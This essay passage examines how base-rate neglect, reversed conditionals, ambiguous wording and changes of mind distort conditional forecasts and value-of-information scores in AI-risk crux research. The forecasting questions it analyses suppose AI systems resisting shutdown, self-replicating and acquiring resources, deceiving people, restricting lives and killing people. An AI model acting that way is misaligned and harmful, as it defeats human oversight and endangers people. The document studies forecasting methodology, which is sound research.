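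Suppose, more plausibly, that Omar thinks C would come first in 90% of the futures with U. The likelihood ratio is then about 3.9, and P(U|C) should be 30%. If he ignored P(U) altogether and started from even odds, he would answer 79%. His actual answer of 60% lies between these figures, and partial neglect is enough to explain it. For instance, starting from odds of 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 9 would give 56%. His 60% could also be sound and his P(U) too low, in which case P(U) would have to be at least 18%.

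### The classic experiments

The best-known evidence of base-rate neglect comes from *On the Psychology of Prediction*, in which Kahneman and Tversky (1973) described an invented student, Tom W., as intelligent and orderly but not very creative, with a weakness for corny puns and little interest in other people. They asked 65 people how similar Tom was to the typical graduate student in each of nine fields, and 69 others what percentage of graduate students were in each field. Another 114 people, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

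These rankings correlated at 0.97 with Tom's similarity to the typical student in each field and at -0.65 with the fields' estimated sizes. More than 95% of the psychology students thought he was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, although the estimated size of humanities and education was about three times that of computer science. The students also had little faith in the kind of personality test on which the description was supposedly based. Their median estimate was that predictions from such tests would be right 23% of the time.

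Kahneman and Tversky then stated the base rates explicitly. They told 85 people that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. Whatever a sketch contained, the second group's odds should have been 5.44 times the first group's, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out. The first group's answers averaged 50% and the second group's averaged 55%, which makes the second group's odds only about 1.2 times the first's.

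One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, and both groups gave a median of 50%. Without a sketch, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. They evidently understood the base rate but set it aside when given an uninformative description. This matters for crux research because every candidate crux describes a possible future, including those with little bearing on U.

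Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, showed that the effect also occurs without personality sketches. In the cab problem, 85% of a city's taxis are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says that the taxi in a hit-and-run was Green, and a court finds that this witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 taxis, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Green ones and 17 of the 85 Blue ones Green. The probability that the taxi was Green is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. Of 52 people, 36% answered 80%, which was also the median answer, and only about 10% came near 41%. Changing the order of the information or the majority colour did not change the usual answer.

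Bar-Hillel argues that people leave base rates out because they think them irrelevant, not because they can't combine two uncertain facts. She cites an experiment by Lyon and Slovic, who offered people three arguments about the cab problem, including the correct one that both facts matter. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered. The journal version of her work, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), concludes that people do combine the two facts when they seem equally relevant to the case. Base rates seem more relevant when they are causally connected to the case.

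A question about P(U|C) may lead forecasters to underweight P(U) in the same way. C is specific and often looks like a cause of U, while P(U) summarizes everything else the forecaster believes. *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* suggests that people who neglect base rates mistake a question about how probable a hypothesis is, given the evidence, for one about how strongly the evidence supports it. Omar's 60% might fairly express how strongly automated research points towards transformative AI.

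### Answering the question backwards

Two different mistakes lead to the popular answer of 80% in the cab problem. One is to ignore the proportions of taxis. The other, the inverse fallacy, is to give the probability that the witness recognises a Green taxi, which is the inverse of the probability in question. *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* (Mandel, 2014) discusses a medical problem in which the two mistakes give different answers. Of women aged 40 who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Ignoring the 1% would give 89%, and the inverse fallacy would give 80%. Most of the physicians David Eddy asked said 70% to 80%, which fits the inverse fallacy better.

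According to *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Villejoubert and Mandel (2002) made the two possible categories equally likely in every problem, so that ignoring the base rate would not cause errors. Most participants still violated Bayes' rule, and the size and direction of their errors followed the inverse probabilities.

The participants also judged both categories given the same evidence, and these two answers should have added up to 100%. For example, suppose U has a 50% chance, and C happens in 80% of futures with U and 60% of futures without it. Given C, the probability of U is 57% and that of not-U is 43%. A person who reverses both questions will answer 80% and 60%, for a total of 140%. If C were rarer and the two figures were 30% and 10%, the total would be 40%. The participants' totals were likewise above 100% when the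 inverse probabilities added up to more than 100%, and below it when they added up to less.

Training in statistics does little to prevent these errors. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect, but people often take it for the probability that there is no real effect. *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals* found that this was the most common mistake among people who use statistics in their work. Those with more statistical education were less likely to treat a significant result as proof, but they seemed to make other mistakes instead. Even research on these errors can reverse a conditional probability. *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases* defines the true positive rate of a cancer test as the probability that a patient with a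 positive diagnosis has cancer, when it is the probability that a patient with cancer gets a positive diagnosis.

In a forecast about AI, the effect of the inverse fallacy depends on whether C or U is more likely, because

P(U|C) = P(C|U) × P(U) / P(C)

When C is likelier than U, giving P(C|U) in place of P(U|C) makes the answer too high. Ruth put U at 30% and C at 50%. If she believes that C would come first in 80% of the futures with U, her P(U|C) should be 48%. If she answers 80% instead, she will break the conjunction bound and appear to think C far more important than she does. People are especially likely to make this error with milestones on the way to U, since they usually think a milestone likelier than U itself.

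For an event less likely than U, the error goes the other way. Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% and that of some alarming incident at 5%, and thinks the incident would precede 15% of catastrophes. After such an incident, their forecast of catastrophe should be 75%. If they reversed the question, they would answer 15%, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that they found the incident reassuring, because 15% is below their initial 25%.

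### The dispute over how common these errors are

Jonathan Koehler argued in a 1996 review, *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, that psychologists had oversold base-rate neglect. He interpreted the experiments as showing that people nearly always give base rates some weight, and that the amount depends on the task. Kahneman and Tversky's results fit this view, since the difference between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant. In *Integration of base rates and new information in an abstract hypothesis-testing task* (2013), participants judged which of two decks a card had come from, and both the prior probabilities and the clues on the card influenced their answers. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* tested radiologists on the output of software that helps detect disease. Neither complete neglect of the base rate nor the inverse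 fallacy fully explained their errors.

People who partly use the base rate can still make large errors. *Too much or too little information* gave 168 people questions modelled on the cab problem. It classed 53 as not using Bayes' rule at all, and only eight as using it correctly. The wording of a problem also makes a big difference. Mandel reports that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage more than doubled the proportion of correct answers to the breast cancer problem by describing it in numbers of women instead of percentages.

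Mandel also objects that these experiments treat the base rate in the problem as the participant's own prior belief, though it need not be. A real woman of 40 with several known risk factors would be wrong to start from 1%. This objection doesn't excuse Omar, who chose his P(U) himself and has to reconcile it with his other answers. But it makes the classic experiments a less reliable guide to how he will behave, because their participants did not first state a belief and then revise it. Mandel notes that participants often did so in experiments before the 1970s, which led to Ward Edwards's work on "conservatism", a tendency to revise beliefs too little. A forecaster who has just written down P(U) might therefore stay too close to it.

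The forecasts in McCaslin and colleagues' survey look more like conservatism than base-rate neglect. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers ranged from no change in the risk of extinction if a candidate crux happened to a 50% increase. Their average P(U) was 0.25%, and someone who ignored a base rate that low could easily have answered 20% or more. However, the published figures include revisions prompted by the survey's coherence check, so they do not show how often first answers moved too far from P(U).

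The evidence from other professionals is less reassuring. Eddy's physicians overestimated the chance of cancer about tenfold, and Bar-Hillel writes that even trained statisticians commit the fallacy when they rely on intuition instead of calculation. The 43 intelligence analysts in Mandel's 2015 experiment, who were still in training, gave more coherent answers after brief instruction. Overall, gross neglect of P(U) seems unlikely in careful forecasters who think U very improbable, because a jump from 0.25% to 20% is hard to overlook. Omar's jump from 10% to 60% is easier to make and looks less strange, particularly if he has only a minute for each question.

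### Warning signs that make weak cruxes

Neglecting P(C) harms the search for cruxes before anyone has stated a full set of probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues found their candidate cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each interviewee for events that could happen by a given year and would greatly increase their forecast of extinction due to AI, and said that each event had to be at least 10% likely. They then asked for P(U|C), but not for P(C).

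In their interview notes, the researchers describe a general tendency to propose dramatic, improbable events instead of likelier, less dramatic ones. They say their technique may have encouraged this. Their original request emphasized a large increase and set only a minimum for likelihood, so dramatic suggestions were a natural response. In retrospect, they think they should also have asked for P(C), as the model script they published for other researchers does. They also wondered whether the 10% threshold was too low, since interviewees might fix on that figure and overlook more informative events with higher probabilities. When they turned the suggestions into precise questions, they sometimes removed conditions to make the events more likely.

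Because C must have at least a 10% chance, the conjunction bound also means that it cannot coherently multiply a forecast of U by more than ten. Interviewees who described a larger jump had therefore either contradicted themselves or forgotten the 10% requirement, and without P(C) the interviewers couldn't tell which.

A forecaster can choose an improbable event without being incoherent. For one of their "red flags", Rosenberg and colleagues asked AI sceptics about two separate incidents by 2030 in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. If these happened, the median sceptic's forecast of an existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median sceptic gave them only about a 0.2% chance. A forecaster with exactly these figures is 99.8% sure of learning that the incidents did not happen, which would lower the forecast only from 0.1% to 0.098%.

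Such an event therefore has little value of information (VOI). To compare people with very different forecasts, both FRI studies divide this value by the value of learning the answer to U itself, which gives the percent of maximum VOI. For the escalating deaths, the sceptics' median score was 0.01%. A person who held all three median forecasts would score about 0.5%. The two scores differ because the median forecasts can come from different people, and Rosenberg and colleagues scored each person separately before taking the median.

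The table compares this hypothetical person with two other cases, all with a P(U) of 0.1%. The second is a real superforecaster in McCaslin and colleagues' survey, who answered questions about AI systems preventing many people from voting, travelling or using their money. The third case is invented, and its event would only triple the forecast.

| Event | Probability of C | U given C | C given U | Percent of maximum VOI |
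|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating deaths caused by AI | 0.2% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| AI systems restricting people's lives | 0.5% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Undramatic event | 20% | 0.3% | 60% | 5% |

The undramatic event scores about nine times as high as the escalating deaths, even though it would raise the forecast much less. It would precede most of the catastrophes this forecaster expects, so its absence would lower the forecast. The escalating deaths would precede fewer than 3% of those catastrophes, so their absence would barely change the forecast.

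An improbable event is not necessarily a weak crux. The superforecaster in the second row gave C only a 0.5% chance, but thought it would multiply the risk by a hundred and precede half of the extinctions that might occur. Rosenberg and colleagues found a milder case in a question about whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The question was one of the red flags, but its median score of 0.9% of maximum VOI was the second highest among the sceptics' questions for 2030.

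## Conflicts that come from the question and not from faulty reasoning

Forecasters can also give incoherent probabilities without neglecting a base rate or reversing a conditional. They may have changed their minds between answers, or they may have understood the questions differently from the researcher, who then combines answers to different questions. In that case, each answer may be right for the question the forecaster had in mind, and adjusting the numbers to satisfy the law of total probability would only hide the misunderstanding.

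### Learning of C and bringing C about

"If C happens" can mean "if I learn that C has happened" or "if something brought C about and left everything else as it was". The difference is easiest to see when C is a policy that responds to the danger in question.

A researcher asks Nadia, a third hypothetical forecaster, about an AI catastrophe (U) and a strict safety policy (C). Nadia gives fast AI progress a 50% chance and thinks governments are much more likely to adopt the policy if progress is fast.

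| Progress | Chance of the policy | Risk with the policy | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Slow | 20% | 4% | 5% |

Of a thousand equally likely futures, 500 have fast progress and 500 have slow progress. In the fast group, there are 120 catastrophes among the 400 futures with the policy and 40 among the 100 without it. In the slow group, there are 4 catastrophes among the 100 futures with the policy and 20 among the 400 without it. The total is 184 catastrophes, so Nadia's P(U) is 18.4%.

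If Nadia learns that governments have adopted the policy, her forecast rises to 24.8%, because catastrophe follows in 124 of the 500 futures that have the policy. If she learns that they have not adopted it, her forecast falls to 12%. Since P(C) is 50%, the law of total probability requires her forecast before she learns either answer to be the average of the two, and it is, at 18.4%. The policy reduces the risk whether progress is fast or slow, but learning of its adoption raises her forecast because adoption suggests that progress is fast.

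Now suppose that something imposed the policy in all thousand futures, whatever the pace of progress. Then 150 fast futures and 20 slow ones would end in catastrophe, or 17%. If something ruled the policy out everywhere, the figure would be 22.5%. The policy now lowers the forecast instead of raising it, and the two figures average 19.75%, which is 1.35 points above P(U). The average is too high because it leaves out the fact that governments would adopt the policy mostly in the fast futures, where it does the most good.

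Nadia makes no probability error if she answers 17% and 22.5%, because the law applies only to what she would think on learning about C. A gap of 1.35 points is also too small to attract attention, and it could easily be zero. Suppose the policy lowered the risk by four points at either pace, from 40% to 36% and from 5% to 1%. Learning whether the policy existed would then give 29% if it did and 12% if it didn't, while imposing it would give 18.5%, compared with 22.5% without it. Both pairs average 20.5%, which would be her P(U), but the risk is higher with the policy in the first pair and lower in the second. A forecaster may therefore satisfy the law while answering the wrong question. Switching between the two meanings is easier to detect. If Nadia answered 17% for an imposed policy and 12% for the news that there was none, both would be below her original P(U) of 18.4%, which is impossible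 for coherent answers.

If the researcher asks for only three numbers and gets 18.4%, 50% and 17%, the imputed conditional is 19.8%, which is not Nadia's answer in either sense. The policy would then score 0.14% of maximum VOI, and the researcher would discard a good crux. Her forecasts on learning about the policy would score 2.9%, slightly more than the best median score for any 2030 question among Rosenberg and colleagues' "concerned" participants, who thought an AI catastrophe fairly likely.

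### Indicative and counterfactual supposition

Philosophers have long distinguished these two ways of supposing something. *On Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals* (Khoo, 2015) quotes a pair of sentences from Ernest Adams (1970): "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did", and "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have." Almost everyone accepts the first, since somebody shot Kennedy. The second is doubtful unless another gunman was waiting. The first is an indicative conditional, and the second is a subjunctive conditional, which philosophers often call a counterfactual.

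*Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) distinguishes indicative supposition, which concerns what we would expect on learning that something is true, from subjunctive supposition, which concerns how things would be if a "local miracle" or an "ideal intervention" made it true. The standard theory of indicative supposition is conditionalization, which gives the ordinary P(U|C). In Nadia's case, it discards the 500 futures without the policy, leaving 400 fast and 100 slow. For subjunctive supposition, David Lewis proposed imaging in 1976, a rule that moves each future without the policy to the most similar future with it. Nadia's 100 fast futures without the policy become fast futures with it, and her 400 slow ones stay slow, so she ends up with 500 of each.

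Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, compares several ways of calculating the subjunctive kind. One divides the possibilities into cases within which both kinds of supposition agree. Fast and slow progress are such cases for Nadia, and the two calculations are:

Learning of C: P(fast|C)P(U|C and fast) + P(slow|C)P(U|C and slow) = 80% × 30% + 20% × 4% = 24.8%

Bringing C about: P(fast)P(U|C and fast) + P(slow)P(U|C and slow) = 50% × 30% + 50% × 4% = 17%

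The two results differ only in the weights used. Schwarz also states that they coincide when learning of C would not change the forecast of what bringing C about would do. Nadia doesn't meet this condition, because news of the policy would raise her probability of fast progress to 80%, and her forecast for an imposed policy would then also be 24.8%.

This suggests a way to tell an ambiguous question from real incoherence. The researcher can ask Nadia whether she would learn anything from the policy's adoption about AI progress, or about anything else that affects the risk. If not, the ambiguity cannot explain a gap in her answers. If so, the researcher can ask her two separate questions, one supposing she reads in the news that governments have adopted the policy, the other supposing the policy is imposed for reasons unrelated to AI. If her answers about the news satisfy the law of total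 probability and her original answers match those about the imposed policy, the conflict came from the ambiguous question.

Changing the grammar of the question would be less reliable. Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, give the example of saying that a king would have been at home in his castle if his flag had been flying. The sentence is subjunctive, but the flag is only evidence of where the king is. Their main example is a fire alarm in an office where the chance of a fire is 0.5% and false alarms are common. Learning that the alarm has gone off raises the chance of a fire to 3.2%, while intervening to set it off leaves it at 0.5%. The chance of an evacuation is 98% either way. The choice between the two kinds of supposition therefore changes the probabilities of the alarm's causes but not of its effects, and candidate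 cruxes are often interesting for what they reveal about their causes.

The right kind of supposition depends on the purpose. Schwarz connects indicative supposition with testing hypotheses and subjunctive supposition with planning and decisions. A government considering the policy should therefore use Nadia's 17% and 22.5%. A search for cruxes concerns what she will believe once she finds out, so it should use her 24.8% and 12%. For some cruxes, the subjunctive question has no clear answer. AI systems could take over a company's research because of a breakthrough in algorithms or because of a reckless decision by its managers, and "all else equal" doesn't specify which of these Ruth should imagine.

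### What FRI's participants seem to have answered

Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively (by 2030)". They acknowledge that this wording allows both an "all-else-equal" and an "all-things-considered" forecast. They believe most participants gave the latter, based on their written rationales and discussions, so they make few claims about whether participants thought an event would be good or bad in itself. Their example is AI regulation, which might reduce the risk but also be a sign that AI had developed in worrying ways.

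They quote two participants as evidence, both discussing whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. One, a concerned participant with the alias Xander, took such growth to mean that AI had reached human level and almost certainly gone well beyond it. If humanity survived that year, Xander would "go down to maybe 25%". The other, a sceptic, could not see how growth and extinction were connected, but supposed that higher growth could indicate that AI was having a major influence, which could lead to inadequate controls. Both treat growth mainly as a sign of something else. This evidence consists of only two remarks about one question, in a study with 22 participants and 37 questions.

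The forecasts provide better evidence. One of the concerned group's most informative questions was whether respected alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, would change their minds about the risk. The median forecast of catastrophe was 6% if they did and an imputed 32% if they did not. A change of opinion alone can hardly remove that much danger, and misplaced reassurance might even add to it. The answers make sense only if participants considered what the researchers must have learned. The answers about regulation are harder to interpret. The concerned group's medians were 18% with regulation and an imputed 28% without it. Participants may have imagined someone imposing the regulation, or they may have treated it as evidence about the risk and thought its benefits outweighed what it revealed.

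Xander's answer raises a further difficulty. The question did not say that humanity survived the year of growth, but anyone who learns about the growth afterwards has survived it. Lewis (1986), in a postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, gives a similar example. He thought that if the KGB could get its own man elected president, it could also control the news. So he considered it very probable, supposing Reagan worked for the KGB, that he himself would never believe it. But if he learned that Reagan worked for the KGB, he would believe it. Someone who learns C may learn other things with it, whereas a conditional probability supposes only C. Weirich (1983) also denies that the probability of a claim after learning C always equals its probability conditional on C, and offers three counterexamples.

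Lewis thought such cases abnormal, but they are less so when U is extinction. Suppose that growth exceeds 15% in 40 of a hundred possible futures. Humanity dies out in the same year in 4 of these, and later in 9 of the other 36. P(U|C) is then 13 in 40, or 32.5%, but someone who survived to learn about the growth would say 9 in 36, or 25%. If extinction also follows in 6 of the 60 futures without such growth, P(U) is 19%. Using the survivor's 25% as P(U|C) would imply a P(U) of 16%, a gap of -3 points.

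### Different events under the same wording

Xander added a condition to the question, but people can also picture quite different events when they read the same words. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their questions about 2030 explained little of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned participants. They offer this point, which they credit to Alex Lawsen, as one possible reason. For example, if the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system defying powerful governments, while someone who doubts the danger may picture a harmless incident that only technically counts as a yes.

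Suppose two forecasters agree that serious resistance would mean a 40% chance of catastrophe, and a technicality 2%. One thinks that if C resolves yes, there is a 90% chance that the resistance was serious, and the other thinks 5%. Their values of P(U|C) are then 36.2% and 3.9%. Both may be coherent, and they disagree only about what form resistance would take, but comparing these values makes it look as if they disagree about what resistance would imply. Splitting C into serious resistance and technicalities would show where they disagree.

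A single forecaster can give contradictory answers by picturing a different event for each. Suppose someone gives a 3% chance that C happens through serious resistance and a 27% chance that it happens through a technicality, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% after serious resistance and 2% otherwise. P(U) is then 3.1%, P(C) is 30%, and P(U|C) should be 5.8%. The forecaster follows the official criteria for P(C) and answers 30%, but imagines only serious resistance for P(U|C) and answers 40%. The product is 12%, nearly four times P(U). To the researcher this looks like Omar's mistake. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask the forecaster to describe the event they imagined for P(U|C) and then give its probability. This forecaster would say 3%, which removes the conflict. Omar would repeat his original P(C), because he imagined the event he was asked about.

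It is unclear how often this happened in the study. If sceptics tended to imagine harmless incidents, a yes should have moved them less than it moved the concerned group. But on the question closest to Lawsen's example, which was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold with such a finding, while the concerned group's medians were 25% with it and 23% without it. However, this was one of four questions that the researchers specified with particular care and that participants considered for about an hour each. The researchers wrote the other 33 quickly, and participants spent about ten minutes on each, which left more room for misunderstanding.

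### Changing one's mind while answering

A question about C can remind forecasters of something they had left out. In the example from *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, considering a related event moves P(U) from 10% to 13%. Answers of 20% for P(C), 33% for P(U|C) and 8% for P(U|not-C) would imply the 13%. That is 3 points above the original 10%, but the gap doesn't mean the forecaster ever held contradictory beliefs. The law of total probability applies to beliefs held at the same time, and the forecaster gave the 10% before thinking about the event.

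One of Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned participants similarly lowered a forecast of catastrophe from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about AI regulation, explaining that "I did not really include this as part of my original model". News can have the same effect in a long study. This study ran for eight weeks in spring 2023, just after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, and six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts during it. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes seemed to have made a slowdown in AI research more likely. If someone with that history now put P(C) at 50% and P(U|C) at 35%, the imputed conditional would be 25% using the new P(U) and 85% using the old one. With the old figure, C would appear to prevent most catastrophes, although the person thinks it makes catastrophe slightly more likely.

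The obvious test is to ask for P(U) again, without showing the forecaster the first answer or the calculation. If the answer is still 10%, the contradiction is real. An answer near 13% suggests a change of mind, especially if the forecaster can say what they had overlooked, though some people will do the sum in their heads and adjust P(U) just to be consistent. If the change is real, the forecaster should still start from 13% when considering the next candidate crux. If P(U) goes up again with every new candidate, it is more likely that each event seems vivid while the forecaster is thinking about it. The essay treats the inconsistency itself as a sign that C is informative, but by that standard vivid events would count as informative along with real discoveries.

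One pair of results from the FRI study could have any of these explanations. The researchers asked twice about the two incidents with escalating deaths caused by AI. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if these incidents happened was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the longer, more carefully worded version. The imputed figure if they did not happen was 23% both times, so the incidents were linked to higher risk in the first version and lower risk in the second. Participants may have pictured different incidents under the new wording, or realised with more time that the deaths could push governments to act. Some may have begun to think about what the incidents would cause instead of what they would reveal. The medians don't show which of these happened, and they can conflict even when every participant is coherent, because they may come from different people.

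## How inconsistent answers produce spurious cruxes

Neglected base rates, ambiguous questions and changes of mind all leave errors in the numbers from which researchers calculate cruxes. A question that scores well because of such errors, although its outcome would not move the forecaster as calculated, is a spurious crux. The argument for expecting spurious cruxes near the top of a ranking has four premises:

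1. Researchers calculate a question's score from the probabilities that people state.
2. Those probabilities contain errors that have nothing to do with C.
3. When C is irrelevant, an error in either direction raises the score.
4. Researchers pick the questions with the highest scores, and so tend to pick questions with large errors.

The first premise describes the method. The damage that follows from the other premises depends on how large the errors are and how much the questions really differ.

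### How the score works

Value of information is based on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose Ruth learns that C has happened and moves from 30% to 60%. If 60% is right, the move improves her expected log score by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.192

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new forecast from the old one. For a new forecast p and an old forecast q, it is

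D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 - p) ln((1 - p)/(1 - q))

It is zero when the two forecasts are equal and positive whenever they differ, whichever is higher. VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers to C:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U|not-C), P(U))

To get the percent of maximum VOI, we divide this by the VOI of learning U itself, which is

Maximum VOI = -P(U) ln P(U) - (1 - P(U)) ln(1 - P(U))

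With P(U) at 30%, the maximum is 0.611. The percentage is the same for any base of logarithm.

Ruth's score depends heavily on which of her four answers changes to make them coherent.

| Number changed | Old value | New value | Percent of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 30% | 40% | 13% |
| P(C) | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| U given C | 60% | 40% | 4% |
| U given not-C | 20% | 0% | 45% |

A researcher who asks for only three numbers and imputes the fourth gets the 45% without choosing it. Rosenberg and colleagues would have excluded Ruth's answers, because they discarded seven sets of answers with an imputed conditional of exactly 0% or 100%. If Ruth had said 59% instead of 60% for P(U|C), her answers would have stayed in the data with a score of 40%.

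### How imputing an answer magnifies errors

The spread between the two conditional forecasts shows how much C seems to matter. Substituting the formula for the imputed conditional into P(U|C) - P(U|not-C) gives

Imputed spread = (P(U|C) - P(U)) / (1 - P(C))

The numerator is the difference between two stated numbers, so an error in either one changes it by the same amount. The division then magnifies that error by a factor of 1.25 when C is 20% likely and by a factor of 10 when C is 90% likely.

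Suppose C is irrelevant to U, so a forecaster should give U a probability of 30% whether or not C happens. The forecaster correctly gives 30% for P(U) but gives 33% for P(U|C).

| P(C) | Imputed U given not-C | Imputed spread | Percent of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.3% | 3.8 points | 0.09% |
| 50% | 27% | 6 points | 0.35% |
| 80% | 18% | 15 points | 1.5% |
| 90% | 3% | 30 points | 4.4% |

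An error in the other direction has nearly the same effect. If the forecaster said 27% with P(C) at 80%, the score would be 1.3%, so errors that cancel out in a group's average forecast do not cancel out in its scores. For small errors, the score is roughly proportional to the odds of C times the square of the error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the score.

Most candidate cruxes in the FRI study were unlikely enough to limit the effect of inconsistent answers. Across all 37 questions, the median of the concerned group's median P(C) values was 20%. But the group put some questions much higher, including 65% for whether AI would reliably write long programs without bugs by 2030. Its median forecast of catastrophe was 25% if AI did this and an imputed 16% if it did not. A single forecaster with a P(C) of 65% would produce the same nine-point gap if their P(U|C) were only about three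 points above their P(U). People who round their forecasts can easily be off by three points.

For people with very low forecasts of U, an error in P(U|C) can change the VOI score a lot even when C is unlikely. The sceptics' most informative question was whether, by 2030, superforecasters would put the probability of extinction due to AI at 5% or more. The sceptics' median answers were 5% for P(C) and 1% for P(U|C), with a P(U) of about 0.1%. A person with exactly these figures would score 10.5% of maximum VOI. Answering 0.5% for P(U|C) would lower the score to 2.9%, and answering 2% would raise it to 38%.

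When P(U|C) is 2%, the imputed P(U|¬C) is 0%, and any higher answer for P(U|C) breaks the conjunction bound. The score therefore rises with P(U|C) until the answers become impossible. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped thirteen sets of answers from the whole study, including four about this question. The median score of 1.15% comes from the remaining sets.

### Scoring four answers without repairing them

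A researcher could ask for all four numbers and put them into the VOI formula as they stand. This avoids imputing anything, but it adds a different error, which we can calculate exactly.

Let u be the stated P(U), and let m be the P(U) implied by the other three answers, which is the right side of the law of total probability. For any forecast p, ln(p/u) equals ln(p/m) + ln(m/u), and the same holds for the probabilities of not-U. Therefore

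D(p, u) = D(p, m) + p ln(m/u) + (1 - p) ln((1 - m)/(1 - u))

Now apply this to both conditional forecasts and average the results, weighted by P(C) and P(not-C). The average of the two conditional forecasts is m, so the last two terms average to m ln(m/u) + (1 - m) ln((1 - m)/(1 - u)), which is D(m, u). The score is therefore

P(C) × D(P(U|C), m) + P(not-C) × D(P(U|not-C), m) + D(m, u)

The first two terms together are the mutual information between C and U, which is how much a coherent person with these conditional forecasts would expect to learn about U from C. The last term depends only on the two values of P(U). It is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise, even if C has no bearing on U.

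Ruth's unrepaired answers score 17.8% of the maximum, of which 14.1 points are mutual information and 3.7 come from her inconsistency. Suppose she considers another question and says 40% for U whether or not the event happens, so she clearly regards it as irrelevant to U. The question still scores 3.7%, because her stated P(U) is 30%. That is more than the best median score for any 2030 question in FRI's concerned group, which was 2.43%. FRI's published scores do not contain this error, because imputing the fourth number forces the stated P(U) to match the P(U) implied by the other answers.

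The score in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* includes the effect of inconsistent answers by design. The essay's published code takes all four numbers and "doesn't enforce consistency", on the grounds that inconsistency shows an event to be informative. For the essay's forecaster who moves from 10% to 13%, answers of 20%, 33% and 8% would give a total score of 12.7% of the maximum. Inconsistency would contribute only 1.4 percentage points of that, so the event would be a strong crux with or without it.

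The defence works if the aim is to find questions that make people think harder. Someone who moves from 10% to 13% because they had overlooked something has learned from the question. But they learned it in 2026, and the part of the score that comes from this change does not reflect anything they will learn when C resolves in 2030. A researcher choosing which events to watch should leave that part out of the score.

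The researcher can also easily count the same discovery many times. If answering the first question persuades Ruth that P(U) is really 40%, but the researcher keeps using her original 30%, every later question will score at least 3.7%.

The score rewards inconsistency, which makes one of the essay's results hard to interpret. At a session of the forecasting conference Manifest in 2023, half the participants wrote crux questions. The other half made forecasts to judge these questions and others written by a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, without knowing which were the model's. The model's questions scored as more informative on average. This may be because they were better cruxes, or because they prompted more reconsideration or more confusion. Reporting the mutual information separately from the inconsistency would help distinguish these explanations.

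### What happened when the same people answered again

If much of a score is error, the score should change when the same person answers the same question again. McCaslin and colleagues can check this because their superforecasters gave one-minute forecasts to help choose the study's questions, then later spent about 20 minutes on each chosen question. These are the average scores for the questions about 2030 that appeared in both rounds.

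| Event by 2030 | One-minute forecasts | 20-minute forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible | 7.84% | 1.37% |
| AI becomes involved in nuclear weapons control | 1.66% | 0.68% |
| A leading AI system deceives people, with costly results | 1.32% | 0.98% |
| AI systems restrict many people's lives | 0.26% | 3.55% |
| An AI arms race has no clear winner | 0.12% | 0.26% |
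| AI systems make purchases on their own | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 0% | 1.68% |

The three highest scores all fell in the second round, and the four lowest all rose. This is regression to the mean, which occurs whenever a ranking is partly due to chance. Across all these questions and forecasters, the correlation between the two rounds of scores was 0.03 (95% confidence interval -0.25 to 0.31). The probabilities were a little more stable than the scores calculated from them, with correlations of 0.37 for P(C) and 0.2 for P(U|C).

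One superforecaster accounts for much of the change at the top of the ranking between rounds. This person's score for the question about AI systems restricting people's lives rose from 1.8% in the first round to 25% in the second, when they thought such restrictions would multiply the risk of extinction by a hundred. Their score for the pathogens question fell from 43% to 1.2%. Without this person, the second-round average for the restrictions question would have been about 0.5% instead of 3.55%.

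Some of these changes may have had good reasons. The first version of the pathogens question was unfinished, the forecasters had months to reconsider, and 20 minutes of thought should produce different answers from one minute. The one-minute answers might also be so unreliable that even excellent later answers would not correlate with them. The result is therefore better evidence about quick forecasts than about careful ones.

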